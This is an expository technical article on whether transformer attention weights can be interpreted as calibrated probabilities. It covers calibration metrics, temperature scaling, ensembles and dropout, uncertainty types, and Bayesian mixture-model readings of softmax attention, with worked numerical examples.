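# Attention weights as calibrated uncertainty: Bayesian, Gaussian-process and entropic optimal transport interpretations

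## Attention weights and what calibration would mean for them

Attention is the operation that a transformer, the neural-network design behind current large language models, uses to combine information from different parts of its input. For each position in a text, an attention head computes weights over the positions it can draw on and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. The weights are never negative and sum to one, like probabilities. Researchers have found three settings in which a probabilistic interpretation is exact for the weights or for the head's output: inference in a mixture model, a transport problem with a reward for spreading mass out, and regression with a Gaussian process. If one of these interpretations held for the heads of a trained network, a weight of 0.7 on a position would mean that something about that position is 70% likely, but it is difficult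 to say what.

### From query to output

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of one position with the keys of other positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and averages the values with those weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and wrote the operation for all positions at once:

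$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of each query and key vector. For a single query $q$ with keys $k_1,\dots,k_n$ and values $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the same operation takes three steps:

$$s_j = q\cdot k_j, \qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_r \exp(s_r/\tau)}, \qquad z=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

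Here $s_j$ is the score of key $j$, $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight and $z$ is the head's output. The middle step, softmax, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Standard attention sets the temperature $\tau$ to $\sqrt{d_k}$.

Vaswani and colleagues chose the temperature $\sqrt{d_k}$ to make training work. If the $d_k$ components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more components tend to give scores of larger magnitude. The team suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. They did not fit this number to observed frequencies, and training can override it because doubling every entry of the query matrix doubles every score, which has the same effect as halving the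 temperature.

For example, suppose the query is $q=(2,1)$, the keys are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, and the temperature is 1 (the standard rule would give 1.41, but 1 keeps the scores whole numbers). The scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output is $0.665\,v_1+0.245\,v_2+0.090\,v_3$.

Attention entropy measures how spread out such weights are:

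$$H(\alpha)=-\sum_j \alpha_j\ln\alpha_j$$

The entropy of the weights is zero when one key takes all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ keys share it equally. The three weights above have an entropy of 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), out of a maximum of 1.10. At temperature 2 the weights flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and the entropy rises to 1.02. At temperature 0.5 they sharpen to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and it falls to 0.44. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a short proof that the entropy of a softmax always increases with temperature.

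The original transformer had 6 encoder layers and 6 decoder layers, with 8 heads in each attention layer and queries and keys of length 64 in each head. Since each decoder layer has two kinds of attention, that makes 144 heads. In language models, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Chedid (2026) notes in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that beyond the first layer, the value at a position may already contain information from earlier tokens. This matters for any probabilistic reading, because a weight on a word's position is then not simply a weight on that word.

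### What calibration means for a prediction

Calibration has a settled meaning for a classifier, a network that outputs a label together with a confidence between 0 and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$,

$$P(\text{label is right}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. This definition requires an event that either happens or does not, and it applies to a collection of predictions because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

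With finitely many predictions one has to group them. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a binary classifier makes 100 predictions. It has confidence 0.9 on 60 of them, of which 48 are right, and confidence 0.6 on the other 40, of which 26 are right. The accuracy is 0.80 in the first bin and 0.65 in the second, so the ECE is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$.

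ECE can be zero even when a classifier's confidence doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. The same classifier is right 74 times in 100 overall, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every prediction a confidence of 0.74. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score both penalise this. NLL is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true label. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, coded as 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) divides the Brier score by the number of labels, as does the table below. Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting anything other than the true probabilities cannot improve the expected score.

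| Confidence on the 60 and on the 40 | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (original) | 0.080 | 0.588 | 0.194 |
| 0.81 and 0.57 (after temperature scaling) | 0.040 | 0.565 | 0.190 |
| 0.74 and 0.74 | 0 | 0.573 | 0.192 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 (the true frequencies) | 0 | 0.559 | 0.187 |

The uninformative forecaster has a lower ECE than the temperature-scaled one but a higher NLL and Brier score. ECE alone is therefore not enough to compare attention variants.

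### Three ways to repair a classifier's confidence

Temperature scaling, the repair in the second row, divides a trained classifier's raw output scores by a single number, chosen to give the lowest NLL on held-out data. For the 100 predictions above, the best value is about 1.5. It moves 0.9 to 0.81, close to the true 0.80, but moves 0.6 to 0.57, further from the true 0.65, because one number cannot correct overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the fitted temperature the average entropy of the predictions equals their average NLL. Here both are 0.565. Before scaling, the average entropy was 0.464, below the NLL of 0.588, which indicates overconfidence.

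Temperature scaling works well for such a simple correction. Guo and colleagues found ECE values of 4 to 10% for most networks they tested. A 110-layer network that sorts small images into 100 classes had an ECE of 16.5%, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which has thousands of free parameters, overfitted the held-out data and left the same network with an ECE of 25.5%. They attributed part of the miscalibration to the fact that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse.

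Temperature scaling never changes which label scores highest, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear correction of the scores has this property. They trace the idea to a test that the statistician Cox proposed in 1958. They also report that language models are roughly calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning disrupt this calibration. Temperature scaling works only for data like the held-out set used to fit it. Studies reviewed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that accuracy and calibration both get worse when the data shift.

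Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles instead estimate uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same input. Dropout switches off random units of a network for each example, and is normally used only during training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) kept it on after training, ran the same input through the network many times, and took the average output as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. They also proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a stack of probability distributions over functions. They tested the method on carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa. Far beyond the training data, both an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout predicted absurd values, but only Monte Carlo dropout indicated high uncertainty, with a wide band around its prediction.

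A deep ensemble consists of several networks, five by default in the recipe of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, that start from different random parameters and train separately on the same data. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities, which is not guaranteed to be calibrated. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) corrects an ensemble with two fitted numbers, a temperature applied to every member and a factor that scales the disagreement between members. On text classification, this lowered NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and a corrected ensemble of 5 could beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50.

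### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

Two numbers help because an ensemble's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Heiss and colleagues compare the ensemble's members to doctors. A patient should be unsure of the diagnosis if every doctor says the symptoms fit two diseases equally well, or if half the doctors are certain of one disease and half are certain of the other, but should respond differently in each case. These are usually called aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model lacks. Most of the field repeats the definition in Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), that epistemic uncertainty is the part that enough data would explain away.

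The usual measure of an ensemble's uncertainty splits the entropy of the averaged prediction into the members' average entropy, which represents noise, and a remainder, which represents lack of knowledge. For example, if two networks both output (0.5, 0.5) over two labels, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, all of it noise. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from the networks' disagreement, so the average alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

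The split is not entirely clean. According to *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers measure uncertainty in language-model agents, two networks certain of opposite answers show maximal epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement, and almost none if it means the number of hypotheses still in play. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that defining epistemic uncertainty as reducible conflicts with how it is measured. In Young's construction, every training input is of type 0 and its label is a coin flip, while the labels for type 1 inputs all equal one hidden bit. The measure attributes all the uncertainty about type 1 to lack of knowledge, yet no amount of type 0 data reduces it, and a single type 1 example removes it. Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can shrink to zero while this ignorance remains, or can merely reflect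 the scale of the random starting parameters. Disagreement is therefore evidence of ignorance but an unreliable measure of how much there is.

An attention head produces one softmax distribution per query. *Position* (2026), which argues for describing uncertainty by joint distributions, repeats an earlier conclusion that the entropy of a softmax reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. A flat row of attention weights might mean that several keys fit the query or that the query is unlike any in the head's training data, and the row looks the same in both cases.

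### Summing to one is not enough

The softmax turns any list of numbers into non-negative weights that sum to one, so the sum carries no information about the world. In the three-key example, subtracting 50 from the first component of every key gives $(-49,0)$, $(-50,1)$ and $(-50,0)$, all very far from the query, with scores of $-98$, $-99$ and $-100$. The weights are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Standard attention cannot leave weight unassigned when nothing in the context fits.

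An attention weight can be right or wrong only if it refers to an event. The natural choice is the event that the key's position is the source, meaning it holds what the query needs. Calibration can then be tested as for a classifier, by collecting many query-key pairs with weights near 0.665 and comparing that weight with the fraction of pairs in which the key was the true source. The NLL is 0.41 if the first key is the source and 2.41 if the third is. Averaging the NLL over the keys, using the head's own weights, gives 0.83, which is the attention entropy. The entropy is therefore the expected NLL if the weights are the true probabilities.

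Most heads have no such event against which to check their weights. Training compares only the transformer's final predictions with the truth, and the attention weights take whatever values help those predictions. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) describes an attention distribution as "usually neither 'correct' nor 'incorrect'", because the network uses it for a follow-up prediction. Chedid gives an example where a person could supply the missing label: "The scientist placed the sample in the refrigerator because it needed cooling." Readers agree that "it" most plausibly means the sample, so one could check a head's weight on "sample" against human judgement over many such sentences. But training doesn't require any particular head to resolve pronouns, so a poor score might only mean that the tester was wrong to assume the head does so.

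One can also define the event through the weights, by introducing a hidden variable for the source and setting its probabilities equal to the attention weights. Chedid describes this direct model and distinguishes it from one in which the weights follow from Bayes' rule, as they do in a suitable mixture model. The direct model is consistent and makes the head's output an expected value, but its probabilities equal the weights by definition, so it implies nothing about frequencies.

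Pointer networks are the clear exception. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) introduced them for problems whose answer is a list of positions in the input, such as finding which points of a set form its convex hull, the outline a rubber band around the points would take. The network scores every input position and applies a softmax, as attention does, but it outputs the weights instead of using them to average values. Each weight is the probability that its position comes next in the answer. Training maximises the probability of the correct position, so every step has a label and one can check every weight as a forecast.

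Labels make it possible to test whether attention weights are calibrated, but training on labels doesn't guarantee that they are. On sets of 50 points, the pointer network produced the exact convex hull 72.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a network with ordinary attention. When Vinyals and colleagues trained it on sets of 5 to 50 points and tested it on larger ones, accuracy fell to 50.3% at 100 points and 1.3% at 500. They measured only accuracy and the area covered, so their results don't show whether the weights became less confident as errors increased. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were also trained on labels with the same loss, and most were overconfident.

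For ordinary heads, an experimenter can create an event to calibrate against by intervening. *OmniTrace* (2026) traces generated text back to the passage, image or second of video it came from by adding up the attention weight on all the positions of each candidate source. One second of video covers hundreds of positions, so it can hold much of the weight even if no single position stands out. A second version learns how much each head should count by fitting the totals to the measured effect of hiding a source. These scores can be tested because an experimenter can observe whether hiding a source changes the output. But the method fits a weighted sum over all the heads, so a good fit is not evidence that any one head's weights are probabilities.

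*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) uses "attention calibration" in an unrelated sense. There it means spreading a search model's attention more evenly over the parts of a document to reduce its bias towards certain positions, which does not involve observed frequencies.

### Three separate questions

Claims about "calibrated attention" can concern any of three quantities:

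1. Is the weight on a source calibrated? This needs a labelled source, as in a pointer network or in synthetic data where the experimenter planted the source.
2. Is the stated uncertainty of a head's output calibrated? Standard attention states none: it returns one vector $z$. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, are among those who replace the head with a Gaussian process, which returns a mean and a variance for each token. A calibrated variance would produce 90% intervals that contain the true value about 90% of the time, but inside a trained network nobody observes a true value for a head's output.
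3. Is the confidence of the model's final prediction calibrated? Here labels are plentiful, and ECE, NLL and the Brier score apply directly.

A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Temperature scaling of the final layer can cut a model's ECE severalfold without changing any attention weights, so a well-calibrated model may contain heads whose weights are not meaningful as probabilities. Conversely, Chedid shows that even a head that computes an exact posterior mean does not guarantee good predictions, since its output may omit something the next token depends on, or the prediction layer may misuse it.

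The effect of an error in the weights depends on the values. Moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from the second key to the first changes the output by $\delta(v_1-v_2)$. If all three values in the example were equal, the weights would still have an entropy of 0.83, but the output would be the same whichever key was the source. Chedid gives a similar example for whole predictions. If one hypothesis has a probability of 0.95, and the two hypotheses give the next word probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69, the combined prediction is 0.6995. Swapping the two weights would lower it only to 0.6905. A head can therefore be badly wrong about the source with almost no effect on the final answer, but when the values differ sharply, a small error in the weights can have a large effect. This is one reason why the link between attention entropy and a model's mistakes has to be measured and cannot be derived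 from the formula.

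## Softmax weights as the posterior of a mixture model

A mixture model describes observations that come from several possible sources when the source of each observation is unknown. Each source has its own distribution, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that each source produced a given observation. If an attention head's keys stand for the sources and its query is the observation, then under the right assumptions its softmax weights are exactly these probabilities. *Probabilistic Transformers* (Movellan and Gabbur, 2020) gave an early version of this result, and others have since reached it from different assumptions. The algebra is short and undisputed, but it is an open question whether the heads of a trained network meet the assumptions.

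### From Bayes' rule to the softmax

Let the hidden variable $J$ be the position of the source. Before the query arrives, position $j$ has a prior probability $\pi_j$, which may depend on the keys. If $j$ is the source, the query has a probability density $p(q\mid J=j)$, the likelihood of $j$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total, and since every positive number is the exponential of its logarithm, the result is a softmax:

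$$P(J=j\mid q)=\frac{\pi_j\,p(q\mid J=j)}{\sum_r \pi_r\,p(q\mid J=r)}=\frac{\exp\bigl(\log\pi_j+\log p(q\mid J=j)\bigr)}{\sum_r\exp\bigl(\log\pi_r+\log p(q\mid J=r)\bigr)}$$

Attention weights are posterior probabilities whenever each score, divided by the temperature, equals the log prior plus the log likelihood, up to a constant shared by all keys. Both terms matter. In Chedid's example, the query has likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.2 under two sources. Equal priors give posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3, but priors of 0.1 and 0.9 reverse the order and give 0.182 and 0.818.

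To get dot products, suppose that a query is the key of its source plus Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The log likelihood is then $-\|q-k_j\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. The squared distance expands to $\|q\|^2-2\,q\cdot k_j+\|k_j\|^2$, and $\|q\|^2$ cancels because it is the same for every key. This leaves

$$P(J=j\mid q)\;\propto\;\pi_j\,\exp\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

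Standard attention has weights proportional to $\exp(q\cdot k_j/\tau)$. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ equals the temperature $\tau$, the dot products match, but the Gaussian model also penalises long keys. The two formulas agree only if the prior cancels that penalty:

$$\pi_j=\frac{\exp(\|k_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_r\exp(\|k_r\|^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

If all keys have the same length, this is an equal prior. Otherwise a position with a longer key must be more likely to be the source before the query arrives. The query $(2,1)$ with keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$ shows the difference, with $\sigma^2=1$:

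| | Key (1,0) | Key (0,1) | Key (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the query | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Likelihood, up to a shared factor | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.082 |
| Posterior with an equal prior | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Prior implied by standard weights | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.233 |
| Posterior with that prior (the standard weights) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

If queries arose from this model with an equal prior, the third key would be the source of such a query 14% of the time, but standard attention would give it a weight of 0.090. This error would raise the expected negative log-likelihood by only 0.013 nats, because these keys differ little in length.

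### The prior that key lengths imply

Movellan and Gabbur build the length-dependent prior into their model, and Chedid proves that this prior gives an exact match for keys of any length. Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys*, avoid needing it by assuming that all queries and keys are normalised and that the prior is uniform. They argue that normalisation is realistic because many models use it to keep training stable. Strictly, Gaussian noise cannot produce queries that all have the same length. The result still holds if the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere, replaces the Gaussian, because its density is proportional to $\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sigma^2)$ with the same constant for every key of length 1.

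For keys of unequal length, the implied prior is hard to take literally. Standard training has no term that ties the length of a key to how often its position is the source. The prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of origin. Subtracting 50 from the first component of every key lowers the prior probability of the first key from 0.384 to about $1.2\times10^{-22}$, but the likelihoods change to compensate, so the weights stay the same. A head's weights therefore do not determine how likely each position was beforehand.

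Dot-product attention can also produce the equal-prior posterior if the keys have an extra component that contains the length penalty. With keys $(1,0,-\tfrac12)$, $(0,1,-\tfrac12)$ and $(0,0,0)$ and the query $(2,1,1)$, the standard weights are 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. These weights are the posterior under both a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture with an equal prior and a three-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a prior that depends on key length.

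In *Attention*, Singh and Buckley (2023) derive the weights without a Gaussian likelihood. Their hidden variable is a graph edge from the query to one key. Every edge has the same "structural prior", and a potential function scores how well the query and key fit together. If the potential is their dot product, the posterior over edges is the softmax of the dot products, and the head's output is the expected value under that posterior.

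Key length does not appear in that formula, but an edge's probability before the query is observed does depend on it. A potential is not a probability density, so the equal factors are not prior probabilities in the usual sense. If the model also contains the term $-\|q\|^2/2\sigma^2$, a quadratic potential of the kind that Singh and Buckley use elsewhere in the paper, then integrating over all possible queries gives edge $j$ a total proportional to $\exp(\|k_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, the same prior as before.

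The graph model also shows that the posterior depends on which variable is hidden. In standard attention, the hidden variable assigns each query to one key, independently of the other queries. In slot attention, a method for finding objects in images, it assigns each key to one query, so the softmax runs over the queries and they compete for the keys. Suppose we add a second query $(0,1)$ to the example. The first key has a score of 2 with the original query and 0 with the new one. From the same scores, the exact posterior probability of pairing the original query with the first key is 0.665 if queries are assigned to keys and 0.881 if keys are assigned to queries.

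### The output as a posterior mean

The values enter the model as what each source supplies. In Chedid's version, the source supplies a random quantity $Y$ whose average is $v_j$ if the source is $j$, whatever the query. Averaging over the possible sources gives

$$E[Y\mid q]=\sum_j P(J=j\mid q)\,v_j=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j=z$$

so the head's output is the posterior mean of $Y$. The distribution of $Y$ around $v_j$ need not be Gaussian. The posterior mean is also the best estimate of $Y$ under squared error, because any other estimate $a$ has an expected squared error that is larger by $\|z-a\|^2$.

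Movellan and Gabbur instead describe the same output as the most probable value, as does *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* (Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan, 2021). Both papers give the values a Gaussian distribution around each $v_j$ and search for the peak of the posterior with expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing the probabilities of the sources and updating the estimate. One step of EM gives standard attention in the limit where the variance of the values around each $v_j$ becomes infinite.

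For a finite variance, the most probable value and the mean can be far apart. Suppose the three values in the example are 1, 0 and 0, and $Y$ scatters around them with a standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior then has one peak near 1 and another near 0. The head outputs the posterior mean, 0.665, where the density is about 0.4% of its height at the main peak.

The posterior also has a variance. If $Y$ equals the value of its source exactly, then

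$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid q)=\sum_j\alpha_j(v_j-z)^2$$

For the values 1, 0 and 0, this variance is $0.665\times0.335^2+0.335\times0.665^2=0.223$, a standard deviation of 0.47. If $Y$ also scatters around each value, the variance of that scatter adds to the total. The weights and values are enough to compute 0.223, but a standard head outputs only $z=0.665$. A head with a single key whose value is 0.665 would give the same output with zero variance, so the next layer cannot recover the variance from this output alone. A network could preserve it with a second head that has the same weights but squared values, though the standard architecture does not require this. The second head's output minus $z^2$ is the variance, here $0.665-0.443$ (0.223 before rounding).

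Losing the variance can affect predictions because later layers are nonlinear. A Bayesian forecaster would make a prediction for each possible source and then average the predictions, whereas a transformer averages the values and then predicts. In Chedid's example, the values are $-1$ and $1$ with equal probability, and a later layer squares its input. Averaging first gives 0 and squaring first gives 1, and the difference is the variance. The order doesn't matter if the values are next-token distributions. If two sources with weights 0.75 and 0.25 predict $(0.8,0.1,0.1)$ and $(0.2,0.3,0.5)$, the output $(0.65,0.15,0.20)$ is the complete Bayesian forecast.

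Chedid also quantifies the loss when an average hides a relevant distinction. Suppose that two equally common contexts have next-token probabilities of $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$ but lead to the same internal summary. The best prediction any later layer can make is $(0.5,0.5)$, which raises the expected log loss by 0.368 nats per prediction compared with knowing the context. If the final layer predicts $(0.6,0.4)$ instead, the loss rises by another 0.020 nats, the only part that better training of that layer could remove.

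Small errors in the weights have a limited effect on the output. Chedid proves that if no value vector is longer than $B$, the output moves by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the true and approximate weights, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. This distance is 0.050 for the equal-prior and standard weights in the table. With values of 1, 0 and 0, the bound is 0.100 and the error in the output is 0.037.

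### Models in which the tokens are random samples

The derivation so far takes the keys as given. Other analyses assume that the tokens in the context are random samples and derive the prior from that assumption.

Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study denoising in *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*. The clean tokens come from an unknown distribution, and the query is a noisy version of another token from it. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data, and the simplest estimate here gives every context token the same probability. The posterior mean of the clean token is then the output of an attention step with weights proportional to $\exp(-\|q-k_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Because these weights use distances instead of dot products, the prior is equal whatever the lengths of the keys.

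The weights are correct only if the temperature matches the noise. If the true noise variance in the example were 2 instead of 1, the correct equal-prior weights would be 0.481, 0.292 and 0.227, and a head that kept its temperature at 1 would be overconfident, putting 0.629 on the first key. Smart and colleagues point out that the noise level cannot be determined from noisy tokens alone, because a Gaussian cloud of variance $v$ could come from a narrow prior with a lot of noise or a wide prior with little noise.

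When the context is also noisy, the earlier layers of their network clean it. Each layer moves every token part of the way towards a weighted average of the tokens, and the last step compares the original noisy query with the cleaned tokens. In simulations with two clusters, the error approached the lowest possible value as the context and the number of layers grew. They prove that the result converges to the true posterior mean if the context length goes to infinity first and the kernel narrows last, but they verify the proof's conditions only for Gaussian priors. The network has a single head, no learned matrices and no feed-forward layers. They conjecture, but do not show, that trained transformers do something similar.

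Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, keep the dot product. They let the number of tokens go to infinity and draw the tokens from a mixture of Gaussian clusters with proportions $\pi_k$, means $m_k$ and a shared covariance. For a query $z$ and a matrix $U$ that combines the head's query and key matrices, the total weight on cluster $k$ approaches

$$\frac{\pi_k\exp(m_k\cdot Uz)}{\sum_r\pi_r\exp(m_r\cdot Uz)}$$

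The head does not have to learn the prior in this formula, because a cluster with twice as many tokens collects twice as much weight. But the true probability that a noisy query belongs to cluster $k$ contains one more factor, $\exp(-\tfrac12 m_k\cdot S^{-1}m_k)$, where $S$ is the covariance of the noisy tokens within a cluster. Gabet and colleagues note that standard dot-product attention cannot represent this factor. It is the length penalty again, and it can be large. For example, if two equally common clusters on a line have means 1 and 3 and a variance of 1, a query at 2 is halfway between them and belongs to each with probability 0.5. A dot-product head with $U=1$ gives the clusters weights of 0.018 and 0.982.

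The problem disappears if the cluster means have equal length. For two such round clusters, Gabet and colleagues prove that two softmax heads together compute the optimal denoiser exactly. One head is enough only if the within-cluster variance equals the noise variance. Linear attention, which drops the softmax, cannot get arbitrarily close to the optimum, however many heads it has. They also trained two heads by gradient descent on a two-dimensional example and brought the excess error close to zero. Softmax attention can therefore learn to use correct posterior probabilities, at least when the data have the right geometry.

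In *An Analysis of Attention via the Lens of Exchangeability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) treat the hidden variable as a "concept" that the whole input shares, such as the subject of a paragraph. Tokens that carry their own position codes can be reordered without changing their joint distribution, so by de Finetti's theorem they behave like independent draws given some hidden variable. The paper proves that the posterior of this variable keeps exactly the information in the input that matters for the prediction, and that softmax attention with suitable parameters approximates this posterior with an error that shrinks as the input gets longer.

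Zhang and colleagues obtain this result by comparing softmax attention with a variant that uses kernel methods to estimate the average value for a given key. The variant is exact for inputs of any length but normalises its weights differently, and the two agree only in the limit of infinite length. The analysis covers models that read the whole input at once, such as BERT, and does not use the left-to-right structure of GPT-style language models. It also assigns no probabilities to individual positions. A weight of 0.7 is a coefficient in an estimate of an average, so the theorem does not justify reading it as a 70% probability, even for a very long input.

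### Why the identity is no evidence of calibration

Any list of positive weights that sum to one is the posterior of some model. For any positive likelihoods, Bayes' rule returns the weights if the prior is proportional to each weight divided by its likelihood. With the Gaussian likelihoods in the table, for example, a prior of 0.061, 0.250 and 0.688 gives the posterior 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes attention as mixture inference because the weights are non-negative, sum to one and measure how well each key "explains" the query. Any softmax over query-key scores would meet these criteria.

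Standard attention automatically satisfies the Gaussian model's requirement that one prior work for every query compared with the same keys, even though this requirement makes the model seem more demanding. The result holds for all queries and all finite keys, whether the head's matrices are random or trained, so it can't be used to distinguish a calibrated head from an uncalibrated one.

Calibration depends on how the data arise. The weights of a standard head would be calibrated if three things were true:

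1. Exactly one of the positions that the head can draw on is the source.
2. Among contexts with the same keys, each position is the source as often as the length-dependent prior implies.
3. Queries scatter around the key of their source with Gaussian noise whose variance equals the temperature.

The weight would then be the actual probability of the source given the query and keys. A looser condition can replace the last two, namely that the true log odds between any two positions $j$ and $r$ equal $q\cdot(k_j-k_r)/\tau$. Many non-Gaussian distributions also satisfy it. Calibrated weights need not be informative. For example, if the source is equally often in each of three positions, weights of 1/3 for every query are calibrated.

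The literal Gaussian version is implausible for a standard head. Vaswani and colleagues justified their scaling by assuming that each component of a query has variance 1. With keys of length 64 the temperature is 8, so the Gaussian model requires noise of variance 8 in each component, which is more than the component's total variance. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the Gaussian assumption may not hold in practice, and they replace each key with several Gaussians, which can approximate any smooth, bounded density on a bounded region if there are enough of them. On three long-sequence tasks, a transformer with 4 such heads averaged 61.85% accuracy, compared with 61.49% for 8 ordinary heads. They measured accuracy and the amount of computation, so the results don't show whether the weights became better probabilities.

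Gabbur and colleagues used the mixture model to adjust keys after training. Their method moves each key towards the queries that give it weight, then computes the output. In the example, with equal trust in the old key and the query, the first key would move from $(1,0)$ to $(1.40,0.40)$. They tested the method on image segmentation in which a person corrects the outline by clicking. With no clicks, it raised the average overlap with the true outline by about 10 percentage points. This is evidence that the mixture model helps in designing attention layers, but they did not compare weights with frequencies either.

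Training gives no general reason to expect the conditions to hold. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM* describes what changes the scores. If $L$ is the model's loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\frac{\alpha_j}{\tau}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot(v_j-z)$$

Gradient descent raises a key's score only if that key's value would reduce the loss more than the current weighted average does. Suppose the values are 1, 0 and 0 and a higher output would reduce the loss. Training then raises the score of the first key and lowers the others, whether or not the first position is the source. In a pointer network, which trains on labelled positions, the gradient of the loss with respect to score $j$ at temperature 1 is $\alpha_j-y_j$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct position and 0 for the others. It averages to zero when the average weight on a position equals how often that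 position is correct. The gradient for an ordinary head has no $y_j$ term, so it can average to zero without the weights matching those frequencies.

### A query far from every key

Even a correct mixture model gives misleading weights for a query that it does not cover. Scaling the example query by ten, to $(20,10)$, changes the scores to 20, 10 and 0 and gives the first key a weight of 0.99995. The attention entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.0005. Yet the distance from the query to the nearest key grows from 1.4 to 21.5, in a model where the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

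With equal variances, the log odds between two keys are a linear function of the query, so they keep growing as the query moves away, unless it moves in a direction that favours neither key. Both keys here are very far from the query, but the second is slightly further, and at this distance a small difference produces a likelihood ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The length-dependent prior does not cause the near-certain weight, because an equal prior also gives 0.99995.

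The denominator of Bayes' rule is the density of the query under the whole mixture model. With the length-dependent prior, it is 0.034 for the original query and about $10^{-101}$ for the longer one, which would be overwhelming evidence that the longer query did not come from any of these keys. The softmax divides by this density and returns only the ratios, so its weights don't reflect this evidence. They are probabilities on the assumption that one of the keys is the source.

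A mixture model can drop that assumption by including a source that means "none of these". If this source has a prior probability of 1% and a wide Gaussian centred on zero with a variance of 100, it receives about 0.05% of the weight for the original query and practically all of it for the longer one. Standard attention has no direct way to include such a source, because the source's different variance leaves a term in $\|q\|^2$ in its log likelihood that no longer cancels, while a dot-product score is linear in the query. A Gaussian process instead returns a larger variance for the longer query.

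## Softmax weights as the solution of an entropic optimal transport problem

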